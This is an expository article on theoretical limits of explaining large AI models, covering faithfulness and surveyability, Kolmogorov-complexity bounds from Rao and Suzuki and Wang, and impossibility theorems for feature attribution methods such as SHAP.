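# Impossibility Results for Explaining Large AI Models

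## What it means for an explanation to be accurate and surveyable

An explanation of an AI model is a description of the model, or of one of its outputs, that helps someone understand, predict or check it. People usually want an explanation to be accurate, meaning that it agrees with what the model does, and surveyable, meaning that it is short and clear enough for a person to take in as a whole and check step by step. Several researchers have argued, some with theorems, that no explanation of a large learned model can be both.

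Some models can be explained in a way that is both accurate and surveyable. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases by a fixed series of questions. A clinic might use one to decide whether a patient with a fever needs a same-day appointment, by asking whether the patient is under a year old, has a temperature above 39 degrees, or has had the fever for more than three days. A yes to any of these questions means an appointment. Anyone can read the rules in under a minute, predict the answer for every possible patient, and object to a rule that looks wrong.

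Nobody can read a large language model that way. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Reading them all at one number a second, without stopping, would take about 89,000 years.

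People still rely on explanations of such models. Creditors in the United States who refuse a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that lenders have begun using black-box models in these decisions, and explanation methods to write the required notices. A clinician may also use an explanation to judge whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. If the stated reasons are not the real ones, the applicant may try to fix the wrong problem and the clinician may trust a wrong diagnosis.

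### From weights to outputs

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The numbers then pass through a stack of layers. In a simple layer, each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Other layers also use learned weights to combine numbers from different places in the text. Kimi K3, the model on which K3.1 Pro builds, has 93 layers according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every possible next token. The software picks a token with a high score, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

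Training starts with random weights and repeatedly changes each one slightly in whatever direction reduces the error on the training data, so no person chooses their values.

K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its weights at a time, because part of the network selects which groups of weights to apply. A human checker doing one multiplication a second would still need about 3,300 years to work through the step that produces one token.

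A description can be quick to read and still explain little, as a toy network with nine weights and constants shows. The network has two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1. One unit computes x + y and another computes x + y − 1, and both replace a negative result with zero. The output is the first unit's value minus twice the second's. This gives 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 0 when both are 1. So the network outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. That sentence is an explanation, while the list of weights and constants (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2, 0) hardly explains the network, even though it determines every output and anyone can compute with it.

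Finding a sentence that explains a model made of nine numbers takes a minute, but nobody knows in advance whether a model made of trillions can be explained in a sentence, or even a book. *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (2022) attributes part of the difficulty to features, the properties of the input on which a model's output depends. The designers of a decision tree start with features that people can interpret, such as temperature, whereas a network learns its own features and how they interact.

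### Faithful

In machine learning, "accurate" also describes how well a model does its task, so researchers usually call an explanation that agrees with its model *faithful*. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects how the model reached that prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because it gives the judge no reason for doubt.

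A *global* explanation covers the model on all inputs, and a *local* one covers a single input or a small region around it. For the toy network, "exactly one input is 1" is a global explanation, and "the output is 1 here because x is 1 and y is 0" is a local one. Even a global explanation needs a stated set of inputs. For example, "exactly one input is 1" doesn't explain why the toy network outputs −1 when x = 3 and y = 0. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) defines faithfulness, for explanations that can stand in for the model, as how closely they approximate it over a set of inputs of interest.

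There are also two ways to summarize the disagreements. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats both the model and the explanation as functions and measures the distance between their outputs on each input. The *worst-case error* is the largest such distance on any input. The *average error* is the mean distance over inputs drawn from a stated distribution. For example, someone might explain the toy network by saying that it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. This is right in three cases out of four, so the worst-case error is 1, and the average error is 0.25 if all four inputs are equally common. If both inputs are 1 only once in a million times, the average error falls to one in a million, but the worst-case error stays at 1. The average error can never exceed the worst-case error, so a limit on the worst case also limits the average. A low average error doesn't guarantee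 that the explanation is accurate on any particular input.

Rao's definitions compare only the explanation's outputs with the model's. Jacovi and Goldberg also require the explanation to reflect the model's true reasoning process. An explanation could match every output while describing a procedure quite different from the one the network carries out, so it matters which standard a given theorem uses.

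Measuring faithfulness raises a further difficulty, at least for local explanations that score or select parts of the input. Shanklin and colleagues compared three standard measures:

- *Sufficiency*: keep only the words that the explanation picks out, and see whether the model's score for its prediction holds up.
- *Comprehensiveness*: delete those words, and see whether the score drops.
- *Infidelity*: alter the input in many ways, and compare the actual changes in the score with the changes that the explanation's numbers predict.

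A film review might contain both "superb" and "delightful", either of which is enough for the model to classify it as positive. An explanation that highlights only "superb" does very well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, because the score stays high when "superb" is deleted and "delightful" remains. Shanklin and colleagues proved that any two of the three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They think the general idea of faithfulness leaves some choices open, and that people have to settle them based on how the explanation will be used. That seems right, so a claim that an explanation is faithful is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs, the kind of error and the test.

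### Surveyable

The word "surveyable" comes from the philosophy of mathematics. The mathematician David Hilbert used the idea in his work on the foundations of proof, and Ludwig Wittgenstein took it up in the late 1930s. Wittgenstein wrote in his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* that "only a structure whose reproduction is an easy task is called a 'proof'." Mühlhölzer (2006), in *A mathematical proof must be surveyable*, reads this to mean that people must be able to reproduce a proof with certainty, as they would a picture. On this reading, a person could survey a proof without understanding it.

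Floyd (2023), in *"Surveyability" in Hilbert, Wittgenstein and Turing*, illustrates the point with two rows of strokes, one of ten and one of eleven. Nobody can tell them apart at a glance, since people can take in only about four objects without counting, but the numerals "10" and "11" are easy to tell apart. Surveyability therefore depends on notation as well as on the thing described, so a better vocabulary for a network's parts might make more of it readable. In their present notation, the weights fail even Wittgenstein's modest test, because although a computer can copy the file perfectly, no person could tell the copy from one with a single digit changed.

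The idea reached computing through the four-colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some map needs a fifth colour and considered the smallest such map. They then listed configurations, at least one of which must occur in that map, and used a computer to check that none of them can. The list had 1,482 entries, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026).

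In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his argument. Tymoczko held that proofs are convincing, surveyable by people, and expressible in a formal system. The four-colour proof is convincing and can be formalised, but no person could check its calculations in a lifetime. Confidence in the theorem therefore rests partly on confidence in a machine, which is an empirical matter, and Tymoczko concluded that experiment had entered mathematics.

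Secco and Pereira also find that Tymoczko used "surveying" inconsistently, sometimes to mean seeing the proof at a glance and sometimes to mean checking it line by line. He granted that a complete printout of the computer's work would not be "of much use to human mathematicians". The published weights of a language model are much like such a printout.

A description can have three distinct properties: it can be *short*, a reader can *follow it step by step*, confirming each one, and a reader can *grasp it as a whole*, seeing why the steps add up to the result. *Understanding in Mathematics* (Hamami and Morris, 2023) describes something close to the third property, treating understanding a proof as rationally reconstructing the plan behind it. *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof* (Lamberov, 2024) adds a case between the second and third, in which the reader takes in groups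 of steps, as most people probably do when reading anything long.

The properties do not always occur together. A reader could easily check every sum in the toy network, which has only nine numbers, and still not notice what the network does. By contrast, nobody can check the four-colour proofs by hand, since a 1997 version needed 633 configurations and the 2026 version needs 8,202, but the plan fits in a paragraph. Secco and Pereira make a similar point in defence of Appel and Haken: a reader can grasp the rules that generate the calculations without following the calculations. A reader who knows the general scheme of the four-colour proof knows why the calculations, if correct, establish the theorem, but a borrower who knows that a network multiplies and adds through 93 layers does not learn from this why the bank refused the loan.

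Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. A proof that nobody can follow may still be a good proof, and Georges Gonthier later put the whole four-colour argument into a form that a program can check. Teller's reply applies only partly to AI, because an explanation that nobody can follow has failed at its purpose, unless all anyone needed was for a machine to check it.

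### Four different claims

"Large models cannot be explained" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

An impossibility claim can mean that *no explanation both faithful and surveyable exists*. This is the conclusion of the argument from length. Rao proved that any explanation significantly simpler than the model, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that computes something), must differ from the model on at least one input. The argument that learned systems are irreducibly complex reaches the same conclusion less formally, on the ground that what the networks have learned has no short description. A result about length concerns only the first of the three properties above, so ruling out a surveyable explanation also requires a premise about how much a person can take in.

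An impossibility claim can mean that *a good explanation exists but nobody can find it in practice*. The argument from computational difficulty is that the search is intractable, meaning that no known method runs in a practical amount of time in the worst case as models grow. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) lists computing explanations for neural networks efficiently as one of the field's grand challenges.

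Impossibility can mean that *people can find an explanation but cannot check it*. The argument from computational difficulty applies to checking as well as finding. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), for example, evaluating one kind of error for a given explanation is PP-hard, which means at least as hard as deciding whether more than half of an enormous number of cases come out a certain way. The argument that many explanations fit equally well also applies, because a test that several incompatible explanations pass cannot show which of them is right. In practice, researchers rely on proxies for faithfulness, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating these proxies an open problem, since their results can vary across tasks and models.

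An impossibility claim can also mean only that current methods fail. One example is the argument that common explanation methods give no information about complex models, which is aimed mainly at feature attribution. Feature attribution scores each part of an input by its share in the output. One simple test, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) credits to Adebayo and colleagues, is to replace the model's weights with random ones. If a method still produces the same explanation, it was not explaining the model. A better method would answer this objection, but it would not refute a proof that no suitable explanation exists.

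Some researchers accept that exact explanations are out of reach but reply that approximate ones are enough. Others would build simpler models from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones, and a third group would have machines check the explanations. Much of the dispute is about how far trained networks can be compressed, whether the cases an explanation misses are the ones that matter, and what partial explanations have achieved in practice.

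## The argument that a fully faithful explanation must be long

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, gave an informal version of the argument. He claimed that advanced AI systems will be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately, which he called unexplainability, and that people will be unable to understand some of the accurate explanations the systems do give, which he called incomprehensibility. His two definitions nearly coincide, since under either one, some decisions have no completely accurate explanation that a person can understand.

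One of his examples is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages using a hundred facts about the applicant. An explanation that listed all hundred facts and all the weights would be accurate, but it would just copy the model. Naming only the two most important facts would make the explanation readable, but the other 98 also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them. In another example, a chess program gives up its queen, and the explanation is a demonstration that the move forces checkmate in 12 moves. A full explanation of this kind is a proof that the decision was right, and proofs can be too long for anyone to check.

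The mortgage example doesn't rule out a explanation between the one that is too long and the one that leaves too much out, so Yampolskiy turned to data compression. A decision, together with the data and the model behind it, can be represented as a number. A useful explanation has to be shorter than that number while keeping everything relevant, and no method can shorten every number without losing information. An AI could make only decisions that have short explanations, but he objected that it would then sometimes miss the best decision. He concluded that explanations become harder to understand as they become more accurate, and that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable.

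The point about compression is correct, and the later theorems build on it. But it shows only that *some* numbers can't be shortened. The decisions of actual AI systems may or may not be among them, so the conclusion about all non-trivial explanations doesn't follow.

### Counting the possible explanations

The later theorems measure length by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a string or computes a function. A string that repeats "01" a million times has very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a one-line program can print it. For a record of two million coin tosses, almost certainly no program much shorter than the record can print it. The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, because a program written in one language can run in another if an interpreter is included.

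No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Any program that produces an object sets an upper limit on the object's complexity, but no general procedure can determine whether a shorter program exists. An AI model's weights and the code that runs them set such a limit, and the true complexity may be far lower. For example, if the last layer of a network with a billion random weights multiplies everything by zero, "it always outputs 0" explains the network completely.

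A counting argument shows that most functions have no short description. A function that takes 20 bits (zeros or ones) and outputs yes or no has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible inputs, so a table with one bit per input describes it completely. Each way of filling in the table gives a different function, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. If an explanation must fit on a page of 3,000 characters, at 7 bits per character, it can hold only 21,000 bits. There are therefore at most 2^21,000 different pages, and each can identify at most one function. One-page explanations thus cover at most one function in 2^1,027,576, a number with over 309,000 digits.

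A better notation would not help, because the argument depends only on the description's length. Most of the functions need a description nearly as long as their full table, which fills 50 pages. Fewer than one in a thousand has a description at least 11 bits shorter than its table.

Allowing some mistakes shortens the explanation, though perhaps less than one would expect. If an explanation may be wrong on 10% of the inputs, it can serve every function that differs from it on at most 10% of them. There are roughly 2^(0.469 × 1,048,576) such functions, where 0.469 is the binary entropy of 0.1, or −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9. Dividing the total number of functions by this number shows that covering them all takes at least roughly 2^(0.531 × 1,048,576) different explanations. Most functions therefore still need about 557,000 bits, or about 26 pages. If the input had 30 bits instead of 20,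 they would need about 27,000 pages.

Trained networks, however, are not random functions. A network that takes 20 bits and has a thousand 16-bit weights can be described in about a page by its weights and the code to run them, so it belongs to the tiny minority of functions with short descriptions. The same is true of the largest models. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^40 possible ten-word prompts, and a table of answers to them would be far longer than the weights of any existing model. The counting argument rules out any method that could explain every possible function briefly. Whether a particular trained network has a description much shorter than its weights is an empirical question.

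### How the error depends on the length

Rao expressed the trade-off between length and error as the *explanation error function*. For a model f, ε_f(k) is the smallest error that any explanation with a Kolmogorov complexity of at most k bits can achieve. The error never rises as k grows, and it reaches zero by the time k equals the model's own complexity, because the model's shortest program then counts as an explanation.

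According to the complexity gap theorem, an explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. If the explanation matched the model on every input, it would compute the same function, so its program would also be a program for the model. The model would then be no more complex than the explanation, which contradicts the assumption that the explanation is simpler.

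The proof does not show how many inputs the explanation gets wrong, or by how much. Rao adds that the worst-case error is at least the smallest possible difference between two outputs. For a yes/no model, this means at least one wrong answer. For a model that outputs a probability, two outputs can be almost identical, so the unavoidable error might be in the last decimal place. This is weak support for Rao's further claim that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, readable explanations and negligible error all at once.

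Rao's proof shows that, with high probability, any explanation of a random yes/no function is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs if it is no longer than about 18% of the table. In the 20-bit example, that is nine pages. Rao claims the same for any explanation shorter than the table, but that can't be right. An explanation could list the correct answers for 60% of the inputs and give the more common answer for the rest. It would be about 60% as long as the table and wrong on at most 20% of the inputs.

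Average error poses a more serious problem. Rao states as a lemma that every explanation simpler than the model has both worst-case and average error above zero. This is true of worst-case error, but average error depends on which inputs occur. For example, a model might answer no whenever the first of its 20 input bits is 0, and follow a random table of 524,288 answers whenever that bit is 1. If every input in use begins with 0, the explanation "it always answers no" has an average error of zero, even though a full description of the model would take 25 pages.

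The proof fails in this case. Rao replaces the model with a simpler one that behaves identically on the inputs that occur, and argues that the simpler model plus a list of corrections would be an impossibly short description of the original. But the list of corrections may be as long as the part it replaces, which here is 524,288 bits, so there is no contradiction. The lemma holds if every input has some chance of occurring, but then the average error can be arbitrarily small, since it shrinks as inputs beginning with 1 become rarer.

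Such a case is plausible, because most possible inputs to a language model are gibberish that nobody will ever type. Complicated behaviour on those inputs could greatly increase the model's Kolmogorov complexity without making its behaviour on ordinary inputs harder to describe.

### Smooth models and local explanations

Rao also considers models whose output changes gradually. A function is *Lipschitz* with constant L if moving the input by some distance changes the output by at most L times that distance. One can explain such a function by dividing the input space into small cells and stating one output value for each. Suppose L is 1, each input lies between 0 and 1, and the explanation may be off by 0.1. This method needs 5 cells for one input, 64 for two, and about 1.1 trillion for ten. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, or dimensions.

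This shows that an explanation of that length is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. Rao also offers a lower bound, but rearranging it gives a length that grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Rao states the bound for every Lipschitz function, which can't be right, because a constant function is Lipschitz and has a trivial explanation.

A counting argument does show that the hardest functions need exponentially long explanations. If we divide each dimension into five parts and place in each resulting cell a small bump that rises or falls by 0.1 at the centre, any two different functions built this way differ by 0.2 at the centre of at least one cell. No explanation with an error below 0.1 can therefore describe both. With ten dimensions there are 5^10 cells, so most of these functions need nearly 9.8 million bits, or about 465 pages. The exponential growth holds only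 for functions that are irregular in every cell, and nothing here shows that trained networks are like that. Rao also points out that the data may occupy only a small part of the input space. If inputs with 1,000 dimensions all lie close to a surface with 10, the exponent is 10 instead of 1,000.

Local explanations are easier, because a global explanation that stays within some error everywhere also stays within it near any given input. Rao also gives a length for local explanations that grows only with the logarithm of L times the radius, divided by the permitted error. In a small enough region, stating the function's value at the centre is enough, because a Lipschitz function barely changes there. Rao divides larger regions into smaller ones and assumes that a short program can return the right value for each, without accounting for where the program gets those values. The proof therefore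 covers only the small regions. In such a region, "The output is about 0.7 around here" is a faithful explanation, but it doesn't tell an applicant why the model refused a loan.

### An inequality for models that do their task well

Rao's results concern only a model and its explanation. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, also consider the task and how well the model does it. They argue that four conditions can't all hold at once: the task is complex, the model does it well, the explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful.

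In the slides for a talk, Suzuki and Wang show that it is easy to satisfy three of the conditions. A chatbot that answers every question with "I am an AI" has a short and faithful explanation but is useless. If the task is only to repeat the prompt, a model can do it perfectly and have a one-line explanation. For a good chatbot, the source code and weights are a completely faithful explanation, but nobody can read them.

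Interpretability is hard to define, so Suzuki and Wang replace it with something they think it requires, which is that the explanation be short. If no short explanation exists, then no interpretable one does either. They can then state the result as an inequality. Let x be a prompt, y an output that the task calls for, and e a completely faithful explanation of how the model behaves on x. Then

−log₂ Q(y|x) + |e| + 2 log₂(|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c.

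The terms are as follows:

- *Q(y|x)* is the probability that the model gives to y. Its negative logarithm is the log perplexity, which measures in bits how surprising the model finds the right output. A probability of 1/1,024 corresponds to 10 bits, and a good model has a low figure.
- *|e|* is the length of the explanation in bits. To count as completely faithful, the explanation must allow a program fixed in advance to work out the model's probability for every possible output, as precisely as anyone wishes.
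- *C(y|x)* is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity of the output, meaning the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x.
- *c* is a constant that does not depend on the model, the prompt or the output.

The same inequality holds for averages over all the prompts and outputs of a task. Roughly, the surprise plus the length of the explanation is at least the complexity of the output.

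Suppose the right answer to a prompt is a particular random key of 1,000 bits. A model that gives this key a probability of one half has only 1 bit of surprise, so a faithful explanation of the model needs about 999 bits, ignoring the small terms. A model that guesses at random has 1,000 bits of surprise, and it can be explained by stating that it guesses at random.

The proof turns the explanation into part of a program that prints the answer, y. Someone who has the explanation can compute the probability of every possible output and divide the line from 0 to 1 into intervals, one for each output, with widths equal to the probabilities. Any binary fraction that falls inside y's interval identifies y. A fraction with −log₂ Q(y|x) digits, give or take a few, is enough, because wider intervals need fewer digits. The explanation, the fraction and a fixed decoding program together produce y from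 x, so the whole program must be at least as long as C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that does this. The logarithmic term covers marking where the explanation ends, and the constant covers the fixed programs.

### What the inequality rules out

An output's complexity can never be much greater than its own length, because a program can always just contain the output and print it. For a yes/no answer, C(y|x) is therefore at most one bit plus a constant, and the inequality places no limit on anything. A completely faithful explanation of a single loan refusal, or of a diagnosis that a scan does or does not show cancer, could be as short as one likes. (It might say only that the model is 97% confident of the answer no.)

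The inequality matters more if the explanation must also account for what happens inside the model. Suzuki and Wang point out that one can treat the model's internal values as part of its output. A yes/no classifier then has a very long output, which may also be very complex. But few people who want to know why a bank refused a loan need to reproduce every number the network computed.

The inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the answer. A 500-word answer, at 4.6 letters a word plus a space, has 2,800 characters, or 19,600 bits at 7 bits each. Its complexity is therefore at most 19,600 bits plus a constant, so the inequality can require at most about a page of explanation.

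In practice the required length is often much lower, because the model's surprise counts towards the total. When a task has many good answers, such as writing a story, much of the complexity of any one answer comes from the choice among them, which no model can predict. Suzuki and Wang show that if the output's complexity is replaced by its entropy, which measures how unpredictable the output is on average, the inequality holds however short the explanation is. This is because no model's average surprise can be lower than the entropy. Only complexity in excess of the entropy can force an explanation to be long. Their example is a task with one fixed answer that has no short description. The explanation has to be long because it has to contain the answer, but a reader who wants to know why the model gave that answer already has it.

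The constant can also cancel the requirement. The proof subtracts this constant, which includes three times the length of the program that interprets explanations. That program might be short if explanations are written in a simple formal language. But a program that could turn any English explanation into exact probabilities would have to understand English, and might be as large as a language model itself. If it were that large, the constant would far exceed the complexity of a one-page answer, and the inequality would hold for an explanation of any length. This makes some sense, because people also bring a great deal of knowledge to what they read, and "It solves the quadratic equation" is a short explanation only for someone who already knows how to solve one.

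Suzuki and Wang infer that a global explanation must be at least as long, up to a constant, as the explanation that any single prompt requires, because it has to cover every prompt. That is correct, but if no answer is longer than 500 words, this minimum is only about a page. As they apply it, the theorem does not rule out a one-page global explanation of a model with trillions of weights.

The same proof yields a much stronger result when applied to a long list of prompts at once, which Suzuki and Wang do not do. One global explanation, plus a short fraction for each answer, reproduces the whole list of answers. The explanation must therefore account for the part of the list's complexity that the model's surprise does not. Suppose a bank has assigned random ten-digit account numbers to a million customers, and a model reliably gives the right number for each name. Each number takes about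 33 bits, so a completely faithful global explanation needs about 33 million bits, or nearly 1,600 pages. Language models have learned a vast number of equally arbitrary facts, such as names, dates and spellings. I find this the most convincing form of the argument from length, and it applies to any model that has learned many such facts.

A long explanation can be easy to understand, such as "The model looks the number up in this list" followed by 1,600 pages of account numbers. Suzuki and Wang, however, assume that an excessively long explanation is not interpretable, whatever it contains. They support this with figures on how much people can read and memorize. For example, the record for memorizing pi is 70,000 digits, which is at most 233,000 bits, or 11 pages.

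They also rule out a long explanation that is readable because it is regular, like "01" repeated a million times. A regular text always has a short equivalent, so if no short explanation exists, no long and regular one does either. But an irregular text can be useful without being read in full. People use a directory of account numbers by understanding how it works as a whole and checking any entry they need. Length is a real obstacle when an explanation consists of many different steps that depend on each other, and the inequality does not distinguish that case from a long list of facts.

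It is also uncertain whether the first of the four conditions holds. Nobody can compute the complexity of a task such as conversation, and if a short program could do it well, the conditions would not conflict. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that no such program exists, because computers wrote poorly before large language models. This is reasonable evidence, but it covers only the programs people have found, and a short one that converses well may still exist.

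A complicated task does not always require a complicated model either. Suzuki and Wang prove that a task's probabilities can be arbitrarily complex while a model with a short explanation does almost as well as the best possible one. They start from a simple rule for how often each output occurs, then shift a tiny amount of probability between two outputs, one of which has no short description. Describing the new probabilities exactly takes a long program, because it must specify that output, but the original rule still predicts almost as well as the best possible model. As with average error, the complexity comes from a detail that rarely matters, so they measure the complexity of individual outputs instead.

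Suzuki and Wang acknowledge two main limits. Their theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, so it doesn't apply to one that gets a single probability slightly wrong. They leave bounds on approximate explanations to future work. The theorem also doesn't account for running time. Networks use the same weights many times, so working through what a model does can take far more effort than reading its description. An explanation with low Kolmogorov complexity may therefore still not be surveyable. For example, a short program could play perfect chess by searching through every possible continuation, and its code would be a complete and faithful explanation of its moves, but no person could follow the search and no computer could finish it.

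Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should usually give up complete faithfulness, since they will not give up good performance or readable explanations. In their view, researchers should explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and regulators should assume that explanations will always be incomplete. The exception is when a simpler, less capable model is acceptable, because a completely faithful explanation may then be possible. The advice is sensible, but it depends on knowing which parts matter, and a bound on length doesn't help identify them.

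## The argument that common explanation methods say nothing about complex models

The bounds on length apply to explanations that reproduce a model's behaviour exactly or nearly exactly. Most explanations in use give only a few numbers or a short sentence about one prediction. They are easy to read, but two groups of researchers have proved that these explanations can leave a reader with no reliable knowledge of how a complex model behaves on any other input.

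### How the methods work

The best-known method is SHAP, which Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, describe as by far the most widely used explanation method in science. SHAP is a form of feature attribution that divides a model's output among its features using a rule from game theory. It is *post-hoc*, meaning that people apply it after training.

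Suppose a model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay a loan based on whether they have a high income and whether they have savings. The estimate is 10% for applicants with neither, 20% for those with only a high income, 40% for those with only savings, and 90% for those with both. If the four groups are equally common, the average estimate is 40%.

To explain the 90%, SHAP adds the two facts one at a time. Among applicants with a high income, the average estimate is 55%, and among those with savings it is 65%. A high income adds 15 points if it is added first (from 40 to 55) and 25 points if it is added second (from 65 to 90). Its score is the average of the two, 20 points. Savings add 25 or 35 points, so their score is 30.

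With more features, SHAP averages over every order in which they could come. For d features, the score of feature j is

φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)].

S runs over all sets of features that exclude j, and v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the rest vary. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before j. In the most common version, the remaining features vary independently of the fixed ones, so SHAP may run the model on combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

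Other common methods produce different kinds of explanation:

- A *gradient explanation* gives the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly, such as 2 percentage points per extra $1,000 of income. *Integrated Gradients* averages these rates along a straight line from a reference input, such as a black image, to the actual input. It then multiplies each average by the difference between the two inputs in that feature.
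- A *counterfactual explanation* is another input that gets a different outcome, as in "the model would have approved the loan if your income had been $3,000 higher".
- An *anchor* is a rule that the input satisfies, along with the share of inputs satisfying it that get the same outcome. An example is "the model approves 95% of applicants who earn over $50,000 and have never missed a payment".

SHAP scores are easy to misread. *Explainability is Not a Game* describes a small decision tree that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student does. It predicts 1 for every honours student. For other students, it predicts 7 for arts students from urban homes, 4 for other arts students, and 0 for everyone else. For an honours student in the sciences from an urban home, honours status alone determines the prediction, and without it the prediction would fall to 0. But if all 12 combinations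 of features are equally common, the SHAP score for honours status is exactly 0, while field of study gets −0.5 and urban home about 0.08. Honours status lowers the prediction for arts students and raises it for others, and these effects cancel when SHAP averages them.

### Attributions that do no better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that such misreadings are possible with any feature attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if the scores for an input add up to the model's output on that input minus its average output on a set of reference inputs, called the baseline. In the loan example, 20 + 30 = 90 − 40. A method is *linear* if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.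 SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild conditions.

Suppose someone sees only the scores and wants to know whether a small rise in income would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues measure success by two worst-case rates. *Specificity* is the lowest probability of a right answer among models whose output rises, and *sensitivity* is the lowest among models whose output falls. Tossing a coin gives 50% for both, and always answering "rises" gives 100% and 0%. The theorem is that, if the class of possible models is rich enough, no way of reading the scores can beat this total:

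specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The same holds for any other pair of behaviours near the input, such as "the output changes" and "the output stays the same".

Two models whose only feature is income show why. Suppose half the people in the baseline earn $20,000 and half earn $80,000, and each model's output changes linearly between the values below.

| Income | Output of model A | Output of model B |
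|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 10% | 70% |
| $50,000 | 60% | 60% |
| $80,000 | 70% | 10% |

For an applicant earning $50,000, both models give 60%, and both average 40% on the baseline, so any complete method must give income a score of +20 points in both cases. But earning more would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B, and nobody could tell from the score which model the bank uses.

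The general proof works in the same way. For any behaviour near the input and any score, one can build a model with both by keeping that behaviour near the input and adding a straight line further away, with a slope that brings the average to the right value. For several features, one adds together a function for each, and linearity ensures that the scores don't affect one another.

The proof requires part of the baseline to lie outside the region in question, and the class to include models that are piecewise linear outside that region. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions. Linear models are too simple for the theorem to apply, and most attribution methods describe them correctly.

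A positive score therefore doesn't show that raising a feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't show that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials in cancer, in which researchers concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility rules had no effect on survival. That may be true, but the scores alone can't establish it.

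### Whether ordinary models behave this badly

A worst-case theorem needs only one pair of models that the scores don't distinguish, and training might never produce such a pair. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average cases. They used the functions axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero, and compared the sign of the score at x = 1 with the true direction of change. For suitable baselines, the two disagree between 25% and 50% of the time. This is better than a coin toss, but always guessing that the output falls would do almost as well. If the baseline averages zero, as the proof assumes, that guess is wrong at most about 2 percentage points more often than the score.

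They also ran experiments on five tables of data, covering subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three sets of images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and used explanation methods to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They found the true answers by changing the feature by up to 10% of its range and running the network again. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and two related methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

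The image results are weaker evidence because each feature was a single pixel, and people usually want to know which region of an image matters. The results on tabular data are more convincing. The networks were small and trained in the ordinary way on real data, so the failures don't depend on contrived models.

Gradients have an advantage here because they describe the region the questions are about. If the change is small enough, a gradient gives the right direction by definition. SHAP and Integrated Gradients compare the input with a baseline that may be far away. In the income example, +20 points is a correct comparison between the applicant and the average. It misleads only an applicant who treats it as advice. The theorem doesn't invalidate such comparisons, so it doesn't show that the scores are meaningless.

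Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question first, then running the model on many altered inputs if no existing method is sure to answer it. To find out whether a feature matters, one can try many random values and see whether the output ever changes noticeably. If 1% of the values produce a noticeable change, 300 trials will miss it only about 5% of the time. There must be a limit on how steeply the output can change, since otherwise the change might occur in a range too narrow to hit. The approach also takes many more runs when several features vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a small effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms, if the output never changes faster than the input. A bank could easily run its own model that many times, but a refused applicant usually can't run it.

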